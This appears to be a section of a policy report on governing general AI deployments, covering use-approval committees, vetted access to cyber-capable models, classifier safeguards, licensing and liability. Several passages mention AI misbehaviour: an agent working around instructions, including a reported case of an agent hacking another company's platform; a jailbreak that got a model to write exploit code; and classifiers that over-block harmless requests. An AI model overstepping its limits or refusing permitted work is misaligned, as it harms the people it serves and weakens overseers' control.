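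Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that ISO certification shows whether an organisation followed the right procedures, but not whether a particular system may operate in a particular setting. He proposes giving each deployment a digital certificate that would expire and that an authority could revoke. This would tell an outsider more than an ISO certificate does. But with a general assistant, someone in the organisation would still have to notice each new use and apply for a certificate, so the proposal depends on deployers seeking approval for each use as it arises.

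The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with competence more directly in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Under measure Map 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document processes for making operators and practitioners proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness. Under the preceding measure, they should specify what they will use the system for, so the proficiency is tied to a specified use. NIST sets no pass mark and doesn't certify anyone. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework mainly for developers and doesn't include Map 3.4 among its minimum steps.

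American banks have the most experience of approving models for particular uses, but their regulators' latest guidance excludes general-purpose AI. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April to replace guidance from 2011. Under the new guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it and consider further analysis if it extends the model to a new use. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough influence to get it changed. The other schemes mostly lack such a competence requirement for reviewers.

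However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving each bank to decide on suitable controls. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can act against unsafe practices. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were planning a request for information on generative and agentic AI.

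Hospitals may eventually face more pressure. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, monitor their tools, report safety incidents confidentially and train staff for their roles. The two organisations said a voluntary certification would follow. Hospitals commonly use ordinary accreditation to qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Making AI governance a condition of that accreditation would therefore put financial pressure on hospitals to approve each use, without requiring a new licensing body.

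### An insurer with 400 staff

All figures in this example are invented. An insurer gives its 400 employees a general AI assistant. Its five-member AI committee has approved one use. It lets 150 claims staff draft letters to policyholders with the assistant if they check each letter before sending it. A recruiter now has 200 applications for office jobs and wants the assistant to rank them.

She needs approval before she pastes in the first application. To realise this, she needs a rule that works for tasks nobody has named, so the insurer tells everyone to ask first if a new use would:

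- judge people or help decide what they are owed
- affect a group of people whom no approved use affects
- involve a new kind of confidential information
- let the assistant reach another system or act without a person's consent

Ranking applicants meets the first three conditions. The review then goes as follows:

1. The recruiter describes whom the ranking will affect, what information it needs and how she will use the result.
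2. The committee's lawyer recognises a high-risk use and warns that the insurer could take on a developer's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act if it ranks people with the general assistant.
3. The committee lets her use the assistant to put CVs into a table, but not to rank them. It considers buying a system made for recruitment instead.
4. A technical reviewer tests that system on old applications. He changes the surnames to see whether the ranking changes, and compares the results with experienced recruiters' judgements.
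5. The committee approves the system for one year and for six named recruiters, once they have completed their training.

The lawyer's warning also matters for oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on the problems of building a recruitment system on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds such a system may not get the technical information it needs to show compliance, and the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system. Since a purpose-built product may contain a general-purpose model, the insurer should ask the seller what it knows about that model.

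In the first year, the insurer would spend these hours:

| Who | What they must be able to do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 staff | Recognise when to ask for approval, and know that fluent answers can be false | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| 150 claims staff | Check a drafted letter against the policy | 150 × 2 = 300 |
| 6 recruiters | Interpret the ranking, notice errors and unfairness, and overrule it | 6 × 12 = 72 |
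| 5 committee members | Judge proposals, with knowledge of law, claims, recruitment and testing between them | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Staff who prepare reviews | Describe and test each use | 30 for letters + 80 for ranking = 110 |
| Total | | 722 |

A three-hour general course for everyone would take 1,200 hours. Use approval would save no time if the course lasted only about an hour and 48 minutes. The saving also shrinks as uses are added. Each further use as demanding as ranking would add 152 hours (80 for the review and 72 for training), so three more would bring the total for use approval to 1,178 hours, and a fourth would push it above the total for the three-hour course.

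A better reason to prefer approval is that it concentrates training on the uses where mistakes do the most harm. Each recruiter gets 12.5 hours of training, mostly on ranking applicants, instead of three hours on AI in general. Approval also makes the examiner's problem manageable, because the insurer can test six people on wrongly ranked applications. However, these benefits depend on the recruiter asking for approval.

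### Getting staff to ask

A radiation safety officer can enforce approval because the officer controls what researchers order, and they can't run an experiment until the phosphorus arrives. The insurer's recruiter already has the assistant, so she can put it to a new use without asking anyone. In the surveys of undisclosed use, many employees admitted to hiding what they did with AI, and requiring them to fill in a new form won't make them more open.

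The insurer's committee could also look for unapproved uses by checking weekly totals of prompts by category against its list of approved uses. If recruitment appears in the logs before anyone has asked for approval, someone can ring the personnel department. The insurer could also block CV uploads or configure the assistant to refuse to rank applicants. These measures don't cover chatbots on employees' own phones.

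Fast approval may matter as much as surveillance. If approval takes six weeks and the vacancy closes in two, the recruiter has a strong reason not to ask. The insurer could let one officer approve routine uses within a day, much as under a type B licence, and send only serious ones to the committee. It could also promise not to punish people who report their own unapproved uses.

### Drift and agents

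An approved use can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the recruiter adds a column for relevant experience to her table of CVs and then sorts by it, she is close to ranking applicants. An expiry date on the approval gives the committee a reason to review the use again, and the committee can check a sample of conversations before then. It should also keep the original description of the use, so that nobody can rewrite it to match what happened, as the physicians in Philadelphia did.

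The model may also change, so each approval should specify the version the reviewer tested. A new version should trigger at least a quick retest.

Approving each use is harder with agents because, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the human sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. Suppose the committee approves an agent to arrange interviews. To find out when applicants are free, the agent might search their social media accounts, which no one on the committee had considered. Its behaviour may also change as it accumulates interactions, so a test in March may be a poor guide to what it does in June.

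Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing such risks. This claim seems too strong for slow, reversible work. A manager who reads the log every evening could catch a badly worded interview invitation before the agent sends many more. But an evening review is too late to prevent a mistaken payment or the deletion of a record.

The committee can deal with some of this by limiting what the agent can reach. The interview agent could have access to the recruiters' calendars and a template email, but not to the web. It could also need a person's consent to send more than 20 emails a day. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because an agent may work around an instruction that gets in its way. Reed and colleagues cite a press report from July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform. Even an agent that stays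 within its limits can do harm, for instance by offering early interviews only to applicants with familiar surnames.

### Committees that approve everything

The committee that approves each use works for the organisation that wants it. A refusal visibly delays a colleague's project, while the harm it prevents may never be noticed. Members can also get into the habit of approving requests, especially if they don't understand the technology well enough to object.

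A committee that reviews each use may still approve some it should reject, as has happened with ethics boards for medical research. In 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three commercial boards a proposal to test a surgical gel that didn't exist. Two boards rejected it, but the third approved it. AI regulators could test committees that review AI uses in the same way, by submitting made-up uses with a serious flaw.

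A committee that rarely refuses a proposed use may still be doing its job, because in a good system the safety officer sends weak proposals back before the committee sees them. An inspector would learn less from counting refusals than from choosing ten approved uses, reading the evidence for each and talking to the people who carry them out.

The radiation rules and guidance also contain some useful protections. Frazier and colleagues advise against having the safety officer chair the committee, because someone who runs the programme every day may not be objective about it. The officer should be able to stop any activity that seems unsafe, without first asking management or the committee. An AI officer with the same power could suspend the recruitment system on the day a problem appears, instead of waiting for the next quarterly meeting.

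### The cost to small firms

Approving each use suits organisations that can afford specialists. The 80-hour review of the ranking system amounts to 12 minutes per employee at the insurer, but it would amount to two working days per employee at a five-person brokerage. The brokerage probably also has nobody who could test the system.

A trade association could do the technical review for its members. If 100 brokerages shared the 80 hours, each would pay for 48 minutes. The association could test the product, list its known failures and write the training material. It couldn't judge whether a particular broker knows enough about flood policies to notice a wrong answer, so each firm would still have to check its own people, as hospitals do when they grant surgeons privileges.

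A regulator could also apply the idea behind type C and exempt small firms from needing a committee if they use the assistant only for low-stakes tasks. After a short general course, staff could use it to draft and translate letters, but not to rank applicants or decide claims. This would rule out some uses that might have worked well, but a brokerage that hires one person every two years loses little by reading the applications itself.

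## Could developers carry the burden instead?

If nobody can meaningfully test the broker's staff, the developer could take on more of the responsibility. It could restrict dangerous capabilities to customers it has checked, build safeguards into the product, get the system itself licensed for a task, or compensate the people its product harms. The developer could take some of these measures knowing almost nothing about the broker's business, but others again depend on a list of uses that nobody can complete.

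### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a developer gives some capabilities only to customers it has checked. The developer has to know which capabilities are dangerous and who is asking for them, but it doesn't have to list the model's uses.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic described this as a head start for defenders.

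*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, and required them to meet its security standards. Neither condition concerns the skill of the people who would use the model.

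OpenAI wanted to admit far more people, arguing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams using objective criteria, such as identity checks, that software could increasingly apply.

Both companies now offer several tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), OpenAI's guide to its own programme (now called Daybreak), and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

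| Programme | Identity | Purpose | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Photo ID, plus registration details for organisations | A description of the applicant's security work | No evidence required |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Business verification; organisations only | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Certificates, published work, a past test report or an industry accreditation, depending on the applicant |
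| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key | Defensive work on systems the applicant may test | OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Stronger verification; normally organisations only | Authorised testing, including writing attack code | As for Daybreak Blue |
| OpenAI, biology research | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Research that fits the institution's mission | No evidence required, though OpenAI asks about controls on insiders |

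Applicants mainly have to show who they are and what they want the model for. Only Anthropic's Red Team tier clearly requires evidence of skill. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two testers with certificates such as OSCP, which requires breaking into practice machines in an exam lasting almost 24 hours. Passing the exam shows that testers can hack, but not that they can supervise a model that hacks. Up to 75 people in an approved organisation may have access, and they don't all need a certificate.

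This emphasis makes sense because the gates are meant to stop misuse, and skill makes a criminal more dangerous. But the gates give developers a lot of power over their customers. Anthropic says it may turn down organisations because of the legal environment they work in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

A gate may also require information that the developer doesn't have. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and on Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30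 June.

Developers of open-weight models can't control access this way. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't cut them off. The export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot's open-weight series. These models found the same flaws and could write the same code.

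These were routine flaws, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight models could match Mythos. But Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A gate therefore gives defenders time, which helps only if they fix the flaws they find. Anthropic says that fixing flaws is now slower than finding them.

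Developers can also put a dangerous model inside a narrow product. Claude Security, for example, lets customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, they receive only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a suggested fix, and can't use the model to steal data. This in effect gives the model an intended purpose again, so the developer needs to know less about the user.

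Vetted access can do little for the insurance broker. Interpreting a flood clause isn't a dangerous capability, so no developer would check the claims handler's identity before letting her use a model for it.

### Safeguards built into the product

With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to offer nearly everything Mythos 5 could do without checking each customer. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead and the user receives a notice. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

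Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. At first the weaker model handled most questions about biology and chemistry. Silicon Canals reported a complaint about a conversation whose only input was "Hello".

Even a low rate of flagged sessions can inconvenience many innocent people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions have a harmful purpose, and the classifiers flag 4,000 sessions, including all 100. Then 3,900 of the 4,000 flagged sessions (97.5%) are harmless.

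Classifying requests more carefully isn't enough to avoid this, because people with different intentions can use the same words. As OpenAI noted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the program or break into it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general point in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the email will go to customers or fraud victims.

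Refusals can still be very strict. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often models completed advanced security requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for customers with Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference, so most of the refusals must have come from the model's own training. The figures don't show how often a refusal would have blocked legitimate work.

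Training a model to refuse harmful requests won't protect the claims handler, because she has every right to ask about a flood clause. She needs protection from a wrong answer, and warnings, confirmation steps and safe defaults might provide it.

Many chatbots display a line saying they can make mistakes. It appears beside every answer, so it gives her no particular reason to doubt this one. People do heed some warnings, though, and design seems to matter. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found in 2013 that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about website security certificates, while Firefox users clicked through 33%.

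A warning that appeared only beside doubtful answers would be more useful, and such cues helped physicians in one of the Lahore trials. But someone has to identify the doubtful answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) explains that researchers still struggle to compute a language model's uncertainty reliably.

A confirmation step makes the software wait for a person's permission. Claude Security, for example, doesn't apply a fix until someone approves it. But Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approved 93% of the actions it asked about. Most of these actions were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request may stop reading them. OpenAI now encourages Daybreak customers to have software review an agent's riskier actions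 beforehand, which relies less on human attention.

Safe defaults rely least on the deployer's competence. For example, the reduced safeguards in OpenAI's Daybreak apply only if someone turns them on. For the broker, a good default would be to show the policy's wording beside any answer about cover. The developer of a general assistant has little reason to build this, since few of its customers handle insurance claims. A company that sells a claims tool based on the same model could build it easily, because it knows what the tool is for.

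### Licensing the AI for a task

A doctor's licence covers uses of a drug that nobody has listed, and some health policy researchers want to license clinical AI in the same way. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device regulation has mostly dealt with narrow, well-defined tasks and that language models strain it. As CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working* and Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describe the proposal, it would work roughly like this:

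1. The developer obtains a licence for its base model.
2. The licensing authority sets the model's scope of practice, meaning the clinical work it may do.
3. The model has to reach minimum scores in those areas.
4. It works under supervision in an accredited clinic or hospital.
5. The authority keeps monitoring it, perhaps with regular retests. If it performs badly, the authority can require a correction or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes the disciplinary record.

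Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* reports that liability would shift toward the developer as the model gained independence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, while the developer would be liable, including for malpractice, for lower-risk functions that the model performed more independently.

Supervised practice is the most promising stage, because real patients would bring problems that no examiner had thought of. The authority would still have to describe the model's work in advance, but "managing high blood pressure" is much shorter than a list of every question a patient might ask.

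Utah is letting an AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 long-term medicines without a licensed practitioner. KevinMD's *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (2026) criticises the pilot because the company relies on its own simulations and preprints, with little independent validation. The essay calls for standardised exams, supervision at the start and permission that expires. The pilot does include early supervision. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, but that may be too few to reveal a dangerous mistake that the system makes once in 1,000 renewals.

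The proposal also has problems that extra supervision wouldn't solve. In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it a "clever thought experiment" and asked who would be responsible and whether regulators would have the expertise. The American Medical Association wants physicians to stay central to care. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

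Exams may also reveal less about a model than about a person, because a model's abilities are more uneven. GPT-4 scored well on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but hardly anyone thought it could treat patients alone.

A model's mistake can also harm more patients than a doctor's bad habit, because the model repeats it in every hospital that uses it. Revoking the model's licence would stop the harm everywhere, but all those hospitals would lose the tool on the same day, which might make the licensing authority reluctant to act. The authority would also have to decide how much a developer can change a model before the model needs a new exam.

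This kind of licence suits work that people already need a licence to do. Many American states license insurance adjusters, for instance, so a regulator could base a claims system's exam on the adjusters' syllabus. But the regulator would have no syllabus for most of the other things the broker's staff do with their assistant.

### The dispute over licensing models

Other people want governments to license the most capable models, whatever their use. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, including risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, and suggested that a regulator might enforce these by requiring a licence to deploy a model, or even to develop it.

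Kapoor and Narayanan replied in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that the cost of training capable models was falling too fast for a licence to keep them from people who would misuse them, and that a market with a few licensed companies would expose everyone to the same flaws. Neel Guha and colleagues doubted in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that regulators had the technical criteria or the staff to decide who deserved a licence. They saw more promise in reporting harmful incidents to the government and in audits under its oversight.

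Both sides have since developed their positions. In 2024, Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and others recommended that regulators start with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and probably add more specific rules as they learn. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society more resilient to misuse instead of trying to stop capabilities from spreading. One of Guha's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead a 2025 report for California's governor that favoured transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. That September, California passed a law along these lines, with no licensing requirement. Anthropic has since hired Cuéllar as an executive.

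Project Glasswing partly supports both sides. Anthropic's prediction that rivals would soon catch up fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that nobody can contain these capabilities for long. But the project's partners found thousands of serious flaws in the meantime, so a delay of a few months can be valuable even if permanent restriction is impossible.

The export controls of June 2026 worked much like the withdrawal of a licence, although no licensing law existed. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, concluded that the Amazon researchers' technique had exposed nothing unusual. It pointed out that companies and governments have no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, meaning a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score four things:

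- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

This supports Guha and colleagues' worry about missing criteria, but it also suggests governments will sometimes block a model whether or not they have good criteria. A licensing law could at least require them to give reasons and hear the developer. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think American courts would probably accept a requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model. However, Congress would have to pass a new law, and agencies' procedures may be too slow for AI.

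Regulating only the companies that adapt an AI model may make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In it, a developer builds a general AI model with some level of safety, and a specialist adapts it for a particular field and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

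A simple case with invented numbers shows how the rule can backfire. Each company receives 2 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the safety it adds:

company's profit = 2 × final safety − (safety the company adds)²

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
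| The specialist must reach 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| The developer must reach 1.1 and the specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 1 unit of safety, because adding more would cost them more than it earned. When only the specialist has a minimum to meet, the developer can add nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The product is then less safe than with no rule. When both have a suitable minimum, the product is safer and both companies earn more.

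The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is doubtful when the people harmed are not the customers. The specialist is also closer to the maker of a recruitment tool than to the broker, which adapts nothing. But competence rules could have a similar effect, because developers have less reason to prevent errors if the law makes deployers responsible for catching every one.

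### Product liability

Liability lets a court judge a particular use after it has caused harm, so nobody has to list every possible use beforehand. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

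An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this partly by how the developer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can learn after its release.

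Reasonably foreseeable use is broader than intended purpose. According to the Directive's preamble, it includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A court might reason similarly about a tired user who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it, since automation bias is well known. The preamble also says that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, so a notice that a health chatbot is no substitute for a doctor would do little to protect its developer from liability.

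The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

But the Directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither a family whose flood claim the broker wrongly refuses nor an applicant whom the assistant ranks fortieth because of her surname could use it against the developer. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

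Courts will also have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could compare the chatbot's answers to that column. The claimant would reply that she is suing over the software, which is a product, rather than the answer it produced.

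A developer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but it can try to pass the cost to a business customer. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access to its security models, a customer who breaks the terms must pay for any resulting third-party claims, with no cap. If developers put similar terms in contracts for general assistants, the broker could end up paying for much of the liability the law had assigned to the developer.

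### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers could encourage care by charging careful companies less, but some are refusing to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by adding standard clauses written by the data company Verisk. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It would end cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so a deployer has to read its own policy to find out whether it is covered.

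Insurers worry especially about one error that affects many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses. A small example would be twenty brokers whose AI assistants all misread the same flood clause.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay when a model performs worse than it did when first assessed. If a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it and only 85% later, the policy might pay for the resulting losses.

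To sell such a policy, the insurer must know what the chatbot is for and what counts as a correct answer. The insurer could assess letters about flood claims by comparing a sample with the flood policies. It couldn't do the same for everything that 300 employees might ask a general assistant, so the broker would have to tell it which uses to insure.
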